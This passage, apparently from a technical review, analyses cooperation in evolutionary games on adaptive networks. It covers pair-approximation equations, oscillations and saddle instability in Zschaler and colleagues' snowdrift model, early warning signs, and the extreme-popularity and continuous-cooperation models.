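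Zschaler and colleagues use weak selection for copying strategies (β = 0.1) and strong selection for ties (α = 30). If cooperators earn 0.1 more than defectors on average, a cooperator keeps a disputed tie 95 per cent of the time but passes on its strategy only 50.25 per cent of the time. Ties therefore respond almost at once to small payoff differences, while strategies drift slowly. The rewiring rule does not inherently favour cooperators, unlike active linking in which ties between cooperators last longer. In a random network with equal numbers of both strategies, cooperators earn 8 and defectors 10, so defectors keep practically every disputed tie.

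### The three equations

Let x be the share of cooperators, and let n(CC), n(CD) and n(DD) be the numbers of ties of each type per player, which always add up to 10. F is the probability that a cooperator passes on its strategy in a contest with a defector, and G is the probability that it keeps the tie. One unit of time is long enough for the program to pick each tie once on average. Then

dx/dt = (1 − p) n(CD) (2F − 1),

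dn(CC)/dt = p[xG n(CD) − (1 − x) n(CC)] + (1 − p) n(CD) [F(1 + n(CD)/(1 − x)) − 2(1 − F) n(CC)/x],

dn(DD)/dt = p[(1 − x)(1 − G) n(CD) − x n(DD)] + (1 − p) n(CD) [(1 − F)(1 + n(CD)/x) − 2F n(DD)/(1 − x)].

The first equation describes copying between players with different strategies. Each copying event adds a cooperator with probability F and removes one with probability 1 − F.

In the second equation, the terms multiplied by p describe rewiring. A mixed tie becomes a tie between cooperators if the cooperator keeps it and the random new partner also cooperates. A tie between cooperators becomes mixed if it is rewired to a defector. The remaining terms describe copying. When a defector becomes a cooperator, all its ties to cooperators, including the player it copied, become ties between cooperators. When a cooperator becomes a defector, all its ties to other cooperators, 2n(CC)/x on average,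 become mixed. The third equation is the same with the two strategies exchanged.

The exact number of those "other cooperating partners" depends on how often a defector sits between two cooperators. Equations for the number of such trios would require counts of groups of four, and so on. The pair approximation avoids this by assuming that the defector has as many other cooperating partners as an average defector has in total, which is n(CD)/(1 − x).

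The approximation agrees well with the simulations here. One likely reason is that contests depend only on average payoffs, which the three equations track directly. The average payoff is [1.2n(CC) + 0.2n(CD)]/x for cooperators and n(CD)/(1 − x) for defectors. The approximation did much worse in Lee and colleagues' model, where differences between individual payoffs mattered. *Moment-Closure Approximations for Discrete Adaptive Networks* (2012) reports that, for another adaptive network, the pair approximation captured the qualitative behaviour but significantly overestimated the rewiring rate at which the network splits.

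### From a mixture to a cycle

The share of cooperators stops changing only when both strategies earn the same. F and G are then both one half, so neither selection strength affects the position of the mixture. Solving the equations gives

x = (b − c)/(b − c/2) + e/(20 − e).

The first term is the well-mixed result. In the second, e is the number of extra cooperating partners that a cooperator has compared with a defector, and it satisfies

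e = (1 − p)(20 − e) / [p + (1 − p)(20 − e)].

It is close to 1 when rewiring is rare and falls to 0 as p approaches 1. The mixture therefore contains 39 per cent cooperators when p is very low, 37 per cent at p = 0.9 and 33 per cent as p approaches 1.

Selection strength affects whether the mixture is stable. At α = 0.1, the simulations settled at a mixture for every p, but at α = 30 they did so only when p was low. Linearising the equations, which means following small departures from the mixture, shows that the mixture loses stability between p = 0.2 and p = 0.3. Beyond that point the population circles around the mixture instead of settling there, a change called a Hopf bifurcation. The cycle is tiny at first, and its size and duration grow with p.

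The cycle exists because ties reinforce any small lead in payoff. Suppose cooperators earn slightly more. They keep most disputed ties and gain more cooperating partners, which increases their lead, and defectors slowly copy them. But some cooperators also copy defectors, and they still have many cooperating partners when they switch. Once cooperators are common, this raises the defectors' average payoff until defectors earn more than cooperators. Defectors then keep the disputed ties, and the share of cooperators falls.

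At a second threshold, the top of the cycle reaches full cooperation. This is a homoclinic bifurcation, in which a path that leaves an unstable state returns to it. The population moves ever more slowly as it approaches full cooperation, so in the equations a complete cycle takes infinitely long. At a random moment, an infinitely large population would be at full cooperation with probability one. Zschaler and colleagues stress that cooperators have no lasting payoff advantage. On the ordinary cycles below this threshold, the two strategies earn the same on average over time.

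### Why full cooperation is a saddle

When nearly everyone cooperates, a cooperator has 20 cooperating partners and earns 12. A defector earns 1 from each cooperating partner. A small group of defectors therefore shrinks if its members average fewer than 12 cooperating partners and grows if they average more.

If the defectors average fewer than 12 cooperating partners, cooperators win almost every disputed tie, so a defector loses a mixed tie the first time the program rewires it. It gains a partner only when someone else's moving tie lands on it. Rewiring alone would balance these losses and gains at 10 cooperating partners, and the defectors would die out. If the defectors average more than 12, they keep their disputed ties and still receive new ones, so their lead grows. Full cooperation is therefore a saddle, which attracts populations whose few defectors are poorly connected and repels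 those whose defectors are well connected.

Copying makes the approach harder, because each cooperator who turns to defection has about 20 cooperating partners, which raises the defectors' average. Let D be the average number of defecting partners per defector, which settles at 12(1 − p)/[p + 12(1 − p)]. When defectors have exactly 12 cooperating partners on average, rewiring lowers that average at rate p(2 − D/2), while copying raises it at rate 6(1 − p)(6 + D). The two rates are equal at p = 21/22, or about 0.955. If p is lower than this and α is very large, the defectors always recover.

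Zschaler and colleagues calculated the threshold numerically and found that it approaches 0.952 as α grows. They compared this with 20/21, the value at which rewiring and copying affect ties at the same rate, since one copying event can change about 20 ties. Rewiring therefore has to be very frequent when players have many partners.

However, the threshold also depends on the cost of cooperation, c. At c = 0.5, defectors need 15 cooperating partners to do as well as cooperators, and the same calculation gives a threshold of 0.86. At c = 0.9, they need only 11, and the threshold rises to 0.98. The close agreement with 20/21 is therefore partly a coincidence of choosing c = 0.8.

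Full cooperation becomes truly stable only if the cost of cooperating is low. As the cost falls, the share of cooperators in the stable mixture rises, and when it reaches 100 per cent, the mixture merges with full cooperation, which becomes stable. By the formula for the mixture, this happens at a cost of 10 per cent of b when ties rarely move, and about 5 per cent at p = 0.95. The main example has a cost of 80 per cent. Under active linking, by contrast, ties that change quickly can turn even this high-cost snowdrift game into a harmony game, where full cooperation is stable.

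### Small and large populations

Full cooperation is still an absorbing state, and Zschaler and colleagues found that small populations can end there. With more than about 100 players, the population usually came close to full cooperation, but random fluctuations then drove it away. Defection spread rapidly, and the cycle repeated. These collapses came at irregular intervals, which were longer in larger populations.

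The 12-partner rule may explain why the last defectors are hard to eliminate. If four defectors remain, each with 10 cooperating partners, and a typical cooperator copies one of them, the five defectors now average almost 12 cooperating partners. One or two more such conversions are enough for defectors to earn more than cooperators. These conversions are common because copying is nearly random at β = 0.1. Even when defectors earn 2 points less than cooperators, they win 45 per cent of the copying contests.

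Population size therefore affects how to interpret a run that ends at full cooperation. In a small population, the run may have reached an absorbing state that one well-connected defector could overturn. In a large population, the simulation may have stopped between two collapses of cooperation. Adding a few defectors with many partners would reveal the instability in both cases.

### What the players know

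In the main version, players know how well each strategy is doing across the whole population. Zschaler and colleagues suggest that people might get such information from the mass media. They also tested a version with a limited "information horizon", in which players judge a strategy only by the payoffs of players within a certain number of steps on the network.

At p = 0.98, the cycle was small when players looked only at their nearest neighbours and larger when they also looked at their neighbours' neighbours. When players had information about everyone, the long cooperative periods and short collapses returned. In *A Dynamical Mechanism for the Evolution and Breakdown of Cooperation*, a two-page summary of the work, Zschaler, Traulsen and Gross conclude that the oscillations need only local information, while the route to full cooperation requires players to see far across the network.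 They believe this is because local comparisons allow a few very successful players to collect huge numbers of ties, and the resulting star-shaped networks stabilise the population.

The outcome also depends on whether players copy each other. In *Stability analysis of multiplayer games on adaptive simplicial complexes*, Schlager, Clauß and Kuehn (2021) studied a snowdrift game whose players instead choose the best response to an opponent's current action, which is to defect against a cooperator and cooperate against a defector. Players can also replace a partner with a random cooperator. The population settled at a stable mixture of cooperators and defectors over a very wide range of parameters, with or without additional three-player games.

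In this version full cooperation is not absorbing, because a player surrounded by cooperators will defect even with no defector to copy. Players also respond only to their current opponents, so a strategy gains no extra influence from having collected many profitable ties. This removes the feedback between ties and payoffs that drives the cycles.

### Warning signs before a collapse

Kuehn, Zschaler and Gross (2018), in *Early warning signs for saddle-escape transitions in complex networks*, looked for signals that a population is about to leave full cooperation. They simulated the same snowdrift game with 50,000 players and slowly raised p during the run.

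The onset of the cycles was fairly easy to predict because random fluctuations in the number of mixed ties grew beforehand. Fluctuations in the share of cooperators gave no clear signal. The cycles then lengthened, which helped predict when the population would begin to linger near full cooperation.

Predicting the collapses requires a different signal, because the population leaves a saddle without any change in the parameters. Near a saddle, movement towards it shrinks exponentially and movement away from it grows exponentially. The logarithm of the distance between successive measurements therefore falls linearly as the population approaches the saddle and rises linearly as it leaves. A change from falling to rising is the warning of a collapse. Kuehn and colleagues saw such changes near p = 0.944 and p = 0.957, while cooperation was still increasing.

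Such a warning can come only after the departure has begun, because a chance event triggers the departure. The warning can still be useful, because exponential growth from 0.01 to 0.1 per cent defectors takes as long as growth from 1 to 10 per cent. But Kuehn and colleagues present the game as a qualitative example and set no alarm threshold for it, so they have no false-alarm rate for the game. They measured that rate only for historical measles outbreaks, where the method did better than guessing but was far from perfect.

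Cavaliere, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Detecting the Collapse of Cooperation in Evolving Networks*, studied how to tell whether a community is becoming more vulnerable before any collapse starts. They used the model where newcomers copy a player's strategy and link to each of that player's partners with probability q, and added one defector to a fully cooperative network 20,000 times at each value of q. Cooperation nearly always survived until q passed a threshold, after which the risk of collapse rose steeply. After a collapse, reintroducing a single cooperator was not certain to restore cooperation at any value of q, so recovery is harder than prevention.

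As q approached the threshold, cooperators took longer to eliminate a defector, and defectors reached larger numbers before disappearing. Of the indicators, the average number of ties followed q most consistently. Under weak selection, all the indicators were poor predictors unless the data included values of q close to the threshold. They worked better under strong selection.

In *Machine Learning for Evolutionary Graph Theory*, Yang, Cavaliere and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to predict the outcome of individual simulation runs. The players had fixed ties, used death-birth updating and played a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1. Each run started with 10 defectors among 100 players, and each player had about one chance to change strategy per 100 steps. The inputs were the numbers of players and ties of each type during the first steps. Under strong selection, accuracy was only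 about 60 per cent with data from 30 to 100 steps, and it improved with 500 or 1,000.

Under weak selection, the neural networks missed many of the collapses, especially with short observations. Their accuracy was high whatever the length of the observation, but this is misleading because a program that always predicted recovery would also score well. Without selection, such a program would be right 90 per cent of the time, since 90 per cent of these runs would return to full cooperation.

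### Ties that change regardless of strategy

According to the review *Adaptive Dynamical Networks* (2023), the push towards full cooperation found by Zschaler and colleagues seems "surprisingly generic" and also occurs in other games on adaptive networks. *Resolving social dilemmas on evolving random networks* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2009) found oscillations with a rule that treats cooperators and defectors alike, so oscillations, at least, do not require ties to favour the more successful strategy.

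A player who adopts a new strategy loses every tie except the one to the player they copied. Every τ rounds, each player forms a new tie with a random person. Anyone who reaches 500 ties dies and is replaced by a newcomer with the same strategy and a single tie. The snowdrift payoffs are R = 1, P = 0, T = 1 + r and S = 1 − r. With these payoffs, a fraction 1 − r of a well-mixed population cooperates.

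When τ was 1, populations reached full cooperation up to r ≈ 0.41, where cooperators would make up 59 per cent of a well-mixed population. Above that value, populations settled into a steady mixture of cooperators and defectors, and from r = 0.50 they oscillated. The oscillations grew as r increased to 0.732, where they ended abruptly and a steady mixture returned.

At r = 0.732 the population showed an unusual form of bistability. Starting with 60 per cent cooperators led to the steady mixture, while starting with 20 per cent led to lasting oscillations. Readers could easily miss this difference in a plot of average cooperation, since both strategies survive in each outcome.

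Szolnoki and Perc attribute the oscillations to cooperators with many ties. Groups of cooperators form around them but break up when the central player reaches the 500-tie limit. Defectors then spread until new well-connected cooperators emerge. Players who keep their strategy gain about two ties per round at τ = 1, so they reach the limit after roughly 250 rounds. If this explanation is correct, raising the limit should lengthen the cycle.

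Zschaler and colleagues mention that this model has a transition similar to their own, but the published payoff series differs from theirs. There, full cooperation borders on a steady mixture, and the cycle does not grow large enough to touch full cooperation. The series also varies the payoffs rather than the speed at which ties change.

With τ = 500, the oscillations and mixtures disappeared. New ties were so rare that the network broke into separate groups, each with a single strategy. Cooperators prospered in their groups, while defectors had nobody to exploit. When new ties reconnected the groups, cooperation spread in a burst and then paused again for about τ rounds. The population now reached full cooperation across the whole snowdrift range and in the mild prisoner's dilemma (S = P = 0) up to T = 2.

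In a companion paper, *Emergence of multilevel selection in the prisoner's dilemma game*, Szolnoki and Perc (2009) apply the same tie rule to that mild prisoner's dilemma. Every run ended in full cooperation or full defection, which they report holds for any population size. With 10,000 players, all runs reached full cooperation up to T = 1.1 at τ = 1, 1.6 at τ = 10 and 2.2 at τ = 70. But half the players cooperated at the start of every run, so, as with the critical tie speed of Santos and colleagues, we cannot tell from these limits whether there is a tipping point.

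### Cycles among groups

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff-Driven Coevolution and Oscillatory Dynamics in Hypergraph*, found similar cycles in a public goods game. A hypergraph is a network whose ties can join more than two players, and each such tie is a group with its own common pool. Cooperators contribute 1 to every group they belong to, and the contributions are multiplied and shared out as in *Edge Games*.

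The simulations began with 1,000 players and 300 groups of three. Each player's payoff, multiplied by a sensitivity parameter *a*, set the maximum number of groups the player could join, which was never less than one. Players preferred to join profitable groups and leave unprofitable ones. If a group had no cooperators for 1,000 steps, a new group replaced it, and players with higher payoffs were more likely to become members of the new group.

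| Sensitivity a | Benefit factor r | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3 to 6 | More cooperation at higher r, with about one group per player |
| 0.5 | 3 | About 40 per cent cooperators in a sparse network |
| 0.5 | 4 | High cooperation, frozen, with over 30 groups per player |
| 0.5 | 5 or 6 | Large swings, then almost no cooperation |
| 0.8 | 3 to 6 | Repeated swings, cooperation not sustained |

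Higher benefits can destroy cooperation. Yao and colleagues explain that successful players join new groups too quickly, which brings cooperators into contact with defectors. Cooperation then falls, payoffs drop and players leave their groups. The network becomes sparse enough to protect small clusters of cooperators, and the cycle starts again.

Group size probably contributes to this. The number of groups stays at 300, so groups get larger when players join more of them. The average group has 3.3 members at one membership per player and 10 at three. With r = 6, a cooperator's own contribution returns more than the cooperator put in if the group has fewer than six members, and less if it has more than six. Success therefore makes groups too large for cooperators to recover their own contributions.

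Yao and colleagues note that cooperators sometimes die out by chance during the declining phase, leaving the population permanently in full defection. Low final cooperation at a = 0.8 is therefore weak evidence that full defection is stable, especially because the published curves are averages over about ten runs. If cooperators die out only by chance, the cycles should last longer in larger populations.

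Yao and colleagues measured how regular the swings are by calculating how widely each series spreads over different frequencies. Low values, which they interpret as regular oscillations, were common where cooperators and defectors coexisted. But each calculation used only 5,000 steps, and only one player can reconsider their strategy per step, so the average player had five chances to change. A slow rise or fall during such a short period would also produce a low value. The plots of cooperation against group membership are stronger evidence for a cycle, because they cover nearly the whole of each run and show the population going round a loop.

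## Cooperators always gain ties and defectors always lose them

In the previous section's cycles, whichever strategy was ahead kept its ties. Under a much simpler rule, players ignore payoffs when choosing ties, linking to any cooperator they meet and dropping any defector. Bara and colleagues call this rule "extreme popularity" and could calculate the final network exactly for any fixed number of cooperators. Whether the population ends in full cooperation or full defection depends on how players copy one another and, in short simulations, on when the program stops.

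### How the ties settle

At each step, the program picks two players at random and lets one of them, also chosen at random, decide whether to have a tie with the other, without needing the other's consent. The decider forms a tie or keeps the existing one if the other player cooperates, and breaks the tie or stays unconnected if the other player defects.

Two cooperators therefore always have a tie after the program picks them, and two defectors never do. When it picks a cooperator and a defector, the defector wants the tie and the cooperator doesn't. The result depends on which of them decides, so they end up tied half the time.

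Let s be 1 if one of the players cooperates and 0 if that player defects, and let s′ be the same for the other. After the program picks them, they have a tie with probability (s + s′)/2. If a is the probability that they have a tie at time t, and the program picks each pair once per period τ on average, then

da/dt = (1/τ) × [(s + s′)/2 − a].

While strategies stay fixed, the solution is

a(t) = (s + s′)/2 + [a(0) − (s + s′)/2] × e^(−t/τ).

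The influence of the starting network therefore shrinks by 63 per cent in each period. Twenty players form 190 pairs, so one period is 190 steps. The simulations run for 950 steps, after which less than 1 per cent of that influence remains.

The result is a core of cooperators who all have ties with one another, surrounded by a periphery of defectors. Defectors have no ties to each other, but each has ties to about half of the core. These ties keep forming and breaking. Active linking gives a similar network if cooperators rarely break ties with each other. *Core-Periphery Segregation in Evolving Prisoner's Dilemma Networks* (2011) reports a core of cooperators among human players.

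### What each player earns

The simulations use a donation game with b = 100 and c = 50, values from an earlier experiment with people. Suppose C of the N players cooperate. Once the ties have settled, a cooperator has C − 1 ties to cooperators and (N − C)/2 to defectors, while a defector has C/2 ties. Each tie costs a cooperator c and gives the partner b, which adds b − c to the population's total. The average payoff per head is therefore

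(b − c) × C × (N + C − 2) / (2N).

With 15 cooperators among 20 players, this is 50 × 15 × 33/40 = 618.75. With 20 cooperators it is 950.

| Cooperators among 20 | Cooperator's payoff | Defector's payoff | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −175 | 250 | 143.75 |
| 10 | 200 | 500 | 350 |
| 15 | 575 | 750 | 618.75 |
| 19 | 875 | 950 | 878.75 |
| 20 | 950 | – | 950 |

Although cooperators have more ties, defectors earn more in every mixed population. The fast-tie calculation for active linking explains why. Ties join all pairs of cooperators, half of the mixed pairs and no pairs of defectors, so the assortment r is 1/2. Full cooperation is stable only if r exceeds c/b, so b must be greater than 2c. In the simulations, b equals 2c, so this condition is narrowly unmet.

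When b exceeds 2c, the game becomes a stag hunt with a tipping point where the share of cooperators is c/(b − c). In a group of 20 players with b = 200 and c = 50, for example, 15 cooperators would earn 1,975 each and the five defectors 1,500 each. Cooperators would earn more than defectors whenever at least nine players cooperated.

### Two absorbing states

If everyone cooperates, the ties grow into a complete network. If everyone defects, all ties eventually disappear. Bara and colleagues point out that the copying rule determines whether each of these absorbing states is stable. We can see how by adding a single player with the opposite strategy to each state.

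Suppose players copy partners who earn more. In a population of 19 cooperators and one defector, once the ties have settled, the defector earns 950 and each cooperator earns 875, so defection can spread. In a population of 19 defectors and one cooperator, the cooperator has nine or ten partners on average and earns −475. No defector copies it, and it soon becomes a defector. With these payoffs, only full defection is stable.

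Now suppose that players instead do what most of their partners do. The lone defector's partners all cooperate, so it becomes a cooperator. The lone cooperator's partners all defect, so it may become a defector. But each of those partners is tied only to the cooperator, so any partner who reconsiders before the cooperator does will start cooperating. Full cooperation is now stable, and a single cooperator can disrupt full defection.

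### Copying higher earners

Bara and colleagues ran 100 simulations for each combination of copying rule, tie speed and starting network. Every run had 20 players, 15 of whom started as cooperators. Some starting networks were random, with a 20 per cent chance of a tie between any two players. Others were complete, had two dense communities with few ties between them, or had a few players with many ties. In the last type, the cooperators were either placed at random or were the best-connected players. Another starting network was a closed group, in which all the cooperators had ties with one another and the defectors had none.

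Under payoff imitation, the program picks an existing tie and then one of its two players. That player copies the other if the other earns more. The tie speed is the average number of tie steps per copying attempt. At tie speeds below about 10, most starting networks other than the closed group led to mass defection. Above 10, some cooperation remained at the end of the runs.

This threshold probably reflects the length of the runs. Suppose the ties have settled and 15 players cooperate. About 26 per cent of ties are then mixed. A copying attempt turns a cooperator into a defector about 12 per cent of the time and does the opposite about 1 per cent of the time. The losses speed up as defectors become more common. By a rough calculation, about 60 attempts are enough to eliminate all the cooperators.

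A run of 950 steps includes 950 copying attempts at a tie speed of 1, 95 at a tie speed of 10, and nine or ten at 100. Cooperators should therefore survive in many runs once the tie speed passes about 16, because the simulation ends before the population reaches full defection. This is close to the observed threshold, given that some runs take longer than average to get there. At a tie speed of 100, a typical run would lose only one cooperator.

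Bara and colleagues give a similar explanation. At a tie speed of 10, each pair has had about five chances to change its tie, but there has been only one copying attempt for every two pairs. They conclude that such thresholds would disappear if the simulations ran forever. A simple way to test this would be to make the runs ten times longer. If run length is the cause, the threshold should move from about 10 to about 100. A threshold like the one in Santos and colleagues' model should stay where it is.

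The graphs show the average payoff, not the number of cooperators, so they are easy to misread. In a random starting network, the average payoff is about 142.5. Even if nobody changed strategy, it would rise to about 616 by the end of the run as cooperators gained ties. A high payoff at very fast tie speeds may therefore mean only that most of the original 15 cooperators remain.

### The closed group

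When the cooperators start as a closed group, however, cooperation under payoff imitation does well if ties change slowly or very quickly, and worst at speeds in between. Bara and colleagues attribute this to how quickly defectors join the group compared with how quickly the group converts them.

At the start, each cooperator has 14 cooperating partners and earns 700, while defectors earn nothing. A defector who gains one cooperating partner earns 100, far less than that partner, so it will copy the partner if it gets the chance. Defectors begin to earn more than cooperators when defectors average six cooperating partners, which is equivalent to cooperators averaging two defecting partners. This takes about 300 steps, according to the tie equation.

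At a tie speed of 1, those 300 steps include about 300 copying attempts, which should be enough to convert all five defectors. At a tie speed of 10, there are about 30 attempts, and only two or three defectors are likely to switch. The remaining defectors then have more than 60 attempts to spread defection. At a tie speed of 100, there are about three attempts before defectors take the lead and six afterwards, so few players change strategy.

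Cooperation therefore succeeds at slow and fast tie speeds for different reasons. At slow speeds the population can reach full cooperation, where imitation stops. At fast speeds most cooperators have not had time to switch before the run ends. Bara and colleagues expect that unlimited runs would leave a single threshold speed, with cooperation succeeding below it and failing above it. This would reverse the usual effect of tie speed.

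Full cooperation would still be unstable with b = 2c. If one player in the complete network switched to defection, it would at first earn 1,900 from its 19 cooperating partners, who would earn 850 each. Starting with a closed group allows the population to reach full cooperation but does not protect it against later defectors.

### Copying the majority

In a second set of simulations, players ignored payoffs and responded only to how many of their partners cooperated. In one version, cooperators switched if more than 20 per cent of their partners defected, and defectors switched if more than 80 per cent of theirs cooperated. Most starting networks again led to mass defection at low tie speeds and more cooperation at high ones, but the closed group led to mass cooperation. Some cooperation survived at every tie speed if the cooperators started as the best-connected players.

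When cooperators switched only if a majority of their partners defected, cooperation rose in all cases. Cooperators then had little reason to switch, while defectors continued to join them.

Bara and colleagues expect longer runs from the more realistic networks to end in mass defection in the version where cooperators switch easily. This is plausible when ties change slowly. In a random starting network, an average of 26 per cent of a cooperator's partners defect, enough to make it switch. About 79 per cent of a defector's partners cooperate, just short of the 80 per cent it needs to switch.

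If ties settle before anyone switches, however, the same rule favours cooperation. All of a defector's partners then cooperate, and only about 15 per cent of a cooperator's partners defect. In a large population with a share x of cooperators, the share of defectors among a cooperator's partners is

(1 − x) / (1 + x).

This exceeds 20 per cent only if fewer than two thirds of the population cooperate. The simulations started with three quarters cooperating, so ties that change very fast should lead to full cooperation, and longer runs should make this clearer. Unlike the threshold under payoff imitation, this effect of tie speed is probably real.

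If ties settle instantly and fewer than two thirds of players cooperate, cooperators and defectors both switch strategy whenever they reconsider. A large population then moves towards an even mixture of the two. Full cooperation and this mixture would both be stable, with a tipping point at two thirds cooperators. Simulations that all start with 15 cooperators among 20 players cannot show this bistability.

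### Payoffs and peer pressure together

The last copying rule uses both payoffs and the number of partners with each strategy. A randomly chosen player calculates the Fermi probability of copying each partner who has the other strategy. Partners with the player's own strategy count as zero, and the player switches with a probability equal to the average over all partners.

With β = 1, Bara and colleagues found that cooperation increased at every tie speed. They suggest that most of a defector's partners cooperate, which puts the defector under pressure to cooperate too. They suspect that the starting number of cooperators is crucial, but they did not vary it.

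Peer pressure can explain the result if selection is weak. With settled ties, 15 cooperators and no selection, switches to cooperation would be more than twice as frequent as switches to defection. But β = 1 is extremely strong selection here, because payoffs typically differ by more than 100 and a difference of 5 is enough to make the Fermi probability 0.993. With the published payoffs, switches to defection should be about two and a half times as frequent as switches to cooperation. The published equations therefore do not explain the rise in cooperation, unless the simulations used smaller payoffs in the Fermi function.

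The closed group ended with the lowest payoffs under this rule. When strategies changed very slowly, its average payoff was about 50 below that of the other networks, which Bara and colleagues interpret as the loss of roughly one cooperator. This is consistent with the payoff formula, in which going from 15 cooperators to 14 lowers the average from 618.75 to 560.

### Players who cooperate to a degree

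*Mean-field imitation dynamics on fast assortative networks*, by Russell and colleagues, uses the same tie rule but lets players cooperate to any degree from 0 to 1. A player at level 0.6 bears 60 per cent of the cost on each tie and gives 60 per cent of the benefit. Ties also vary in strength, and they change so much faster than strategies that a tie between players at levels x and y always has strength (x + y)/2.

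Players no longer switch between two strategies. They gradually move towards their partners' levels, giving more weight to stronger ties and to partners with higher payoffs. For a very large population, the speed of a player at level x is the average of

(y² − x²) × p / (x + m)

over all other players' levels y, where m is the average level and p is the Fermi probability of copying. The squares appear because a tie of strength (x + y)/2 multiplies the difference y − x.

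Russell and colleagues prove that everyone converges to the same level of cooperation. The most cooperative players can only move down, and the least cooperative can only move up. Because p is never zero at a finite selection strength, the gap between them shrinks at least exponentially. Once the gap closes, nobody has a different level to copy, so any shared level can be an end state.

If that level is 0.6, average cooperation is the same as in a population of 60 per cent full cooperators and 40 per cent full defectors. But here everyone behaves alike, whereas cooperators and defectors coexist in the opting-out mixture. The average therefore cannot distinguish the two outcomes, but the spread of levels among players can, since it falls to zero only if everyone converges.

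If a disturbance made a few players slightly less cooperative, the population would settle at a slightly different shared level and stay there, because nothing restores the previous one. The shared level must lie within the range of starting levels.

### The level without selection

Suppose a share w of the players start at full cooperation and the rest at full defection. If β = 0, payoffs have no influence and p is always one half. The final level is then easy to calculate because one quantity stays constant.

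Let q be the average of the squared levels. At β = 0, a player's level x changes at the rate (q − x²)/[2(x + m)]. The rate of change of q + m² is the average over players of 2(x + m) times that player's rate, which equals the average of q − x². This average is zero because q is the average of x², so q + m² stays constant.

At the start, everyone is at 0 or 1, so q = w and m = w. At the end, everyone is at the same level L, so q and m² both equal L². Therefore 2L² = w + w², and

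L = √[w(1 + w)/2].

If half the players start as cooperators, the shared level is about 0.61. On a fixed complete network without selection, it would be 0.5, because players would converge to the average. Fast ties raise the level because cooperative players have stronger ties and so more influence on others.

Multiplying the constant quantity by (b − c)/2 gives the population's average payoff per possible partner. Without selection, this payoff therefore stays the same while the population's members converge. At w = 0.5, this payoff is 37.5 per cent of its value at full cooperation. That is lower than the final level of cooperation, 61 per cent, because the ties are also weaker than at full cooperation.

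### Where the factor of three comes from

With selection, the outcome depends on whether more cooperative players earn more. Using the settled ties, a player at level y earns more than a player at a lower level z if

(b − c)m − c(y + z) > 0.

If everyone is close to the same level L, m is about L and y + z is about 2L, so the expression is about (b − 3c)L. More cooperation is therefore advantageous if b is greater than 3c.

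The factor of three comes from the costs of raising a player's level slightly. Each tie strengthens by half the increase, so the player's benefit rises by bL/2 per unit of increase. The player's costs rise by cL from giving more on existing ties, and by another cL/2 because those ties are stronger. The added benefit exceeds the total added cost of 3cL/2 only if b > 3c.

With only full cooperators and full defectors, b > 2c is enough to make full cooperation stable. Stability is harder to achieve when players can also choose intermediate levels of cooperation. At b = 2.5c, a full defector among full cooperators earns less than they do, but a player at level 0.8 earns more, so full cooperation is not stable against small reductions.

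### How many cooperators are enough

Russell and colleagues look for starting shares at which the more cooperative group keeps its advantage while the two groups converge. Let y be the current level of the group that started by cooperating and z that of the other group. Since m = wy + (1 − w)z, the condition above becomes

[(b − c)w − c]y + [(b − c)(1 − w) − c]z > 0.

Neither bracket is negative if

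c/(b − c) ≤ w ≤ 1 − c/(b − c).

This range exists only if b is at least 3c. At b = 3c it contains only w = 1/2, and at b = 5c it extends from 25 to 75 per cent cooperators. Within this range, the more cooperative group never earns less than the other, and Russell and colleagues prove that average cooperation never falls.

The lower limit is the same as the tipping point for full cooperators and full defectors under extreme popularity. The upper limit, which would imply that too many cooperators could be a problem, is unnecessary. The two brackets add up to b − 3c, and y is never less than z, so if b is at least 3c and the first bracket is not negative, neither is the whole expression. Russell and colleagues' range is sufficient for their proof, but starting with 90 per cent cooperators at b = 5c also works.

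Inside the range, stronger selection raises the final level of cooperation, which approaches full cooperation as β goes to infinity. With b = 5, c = 1 and half the players cooperating at the start, solving the equations numerically gives a final level of about 0.72 at β = 1 and 0.92 at β = 5, compared with 0.61 without selection.

Below the lower limit, very strong selection has the opposite effect. Defectors earn more at the start, so cooperators move towards them while defectors barely move. As long as defectors stay near zero, cooperators cannot catch up by lowering their own level. The table shows the resulting levels for b = 5c.

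| Starting share of cooperators | Complete network, no selection | Fast ties, no selection | Fast ties, very strong selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.23 | Near 0 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.35 | Near 0 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.61 | Near 1 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.92 | Near 1 |

Without selection, the final level of cooperation rises smoothly with the starting share of cooperators. Under very strong selection, the same model behaves like a bistable game with a tipping point at a starting share of 25 per cent.

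Russell and colleagues also tried starting levels spread evenly between 0 and 1. After ten time units, average cooperation was at least as high with fast ties as on a complete network. The difference was small when b was below 3c and large above it, especially under strong selection.

### What noise changes

In the second half of the study, each player's level also changes slightly at random, as if players were trying out nearby levels. The population no longer ends at exactly one level and can move beyond the levels it started with.

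In one numerical solution, with b = 3c and β = 1, the population began in two groups, one mostly cooperating and one mostly defecting. The groups first merged around an intermediate level of cooperation, and then the whole population gradually became more cooperative. In a simulation of 11 players with b = 4c, random changes also led to high cooperation when ties changed quickly, but they led towards defection on a complete network.

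The factor of three explains the gradual rise. Without noise, the population stops wherever its members converge, even if a higher level of cooperation would give higher payoffs. Noise keeps producing players who cooperate slightly more or less than the current average. If b exceeds 3c, those who cooperate more get higher payoffs, and others move towards them. At b = 3c, small increases and decreases in cooperation give equal payoffs, but more cooperative players still have stronger ties, so they draw others towards higher cooperation.

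In the numerical results, most players were near a level of 0.8 when b was 3c, whatever the selection strength. When b was below 3c, stronger selection reduced cooperation. For this case, Russell and colleagues estimate the most common level as

1 / √[β(3c − b)].

With b = 2 and c = 1, the estimate is 0.45 at β = 5 and 0.22 at β = 20. It assumes that players' levels are close together, and it matched the numerical results better at high β.

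For the noisy model, Russell and colleagues prove that a stationary distribution, one that no longer changes over time, exists if the variance of the noise, σ², is greater than 4. They also prove that there is only one such distribution at some higher value. The numerical results on stationary distributions use a variance of 0.01, which is 400 times smaller than the existence proof requires, so neither proof covers them.

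That difference matters because noise with a variance of 4 almost cancels the effect of copying. Levels range only from 0 to 1, so such large random changes spread the players nearly evenly over that range. A rough calculation suggests that the density of players would vary by only about 10 per cent between levels. The existence proof therefore does not show that a highly cooperative population can persist.

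Russell and colleagues also prove that small disturbances to a stationary distribution die out if the noise is strong enough, but they do not calculate how strong it must be. There is also no proof that the full noisy equation always has a unique solution over time. The evidence that weak noise leads to lasting high cooperation is therefore numerical, whereas it has been proved that cooperation converges to one shared level without noise.

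## Experiments with people who can choose their partners

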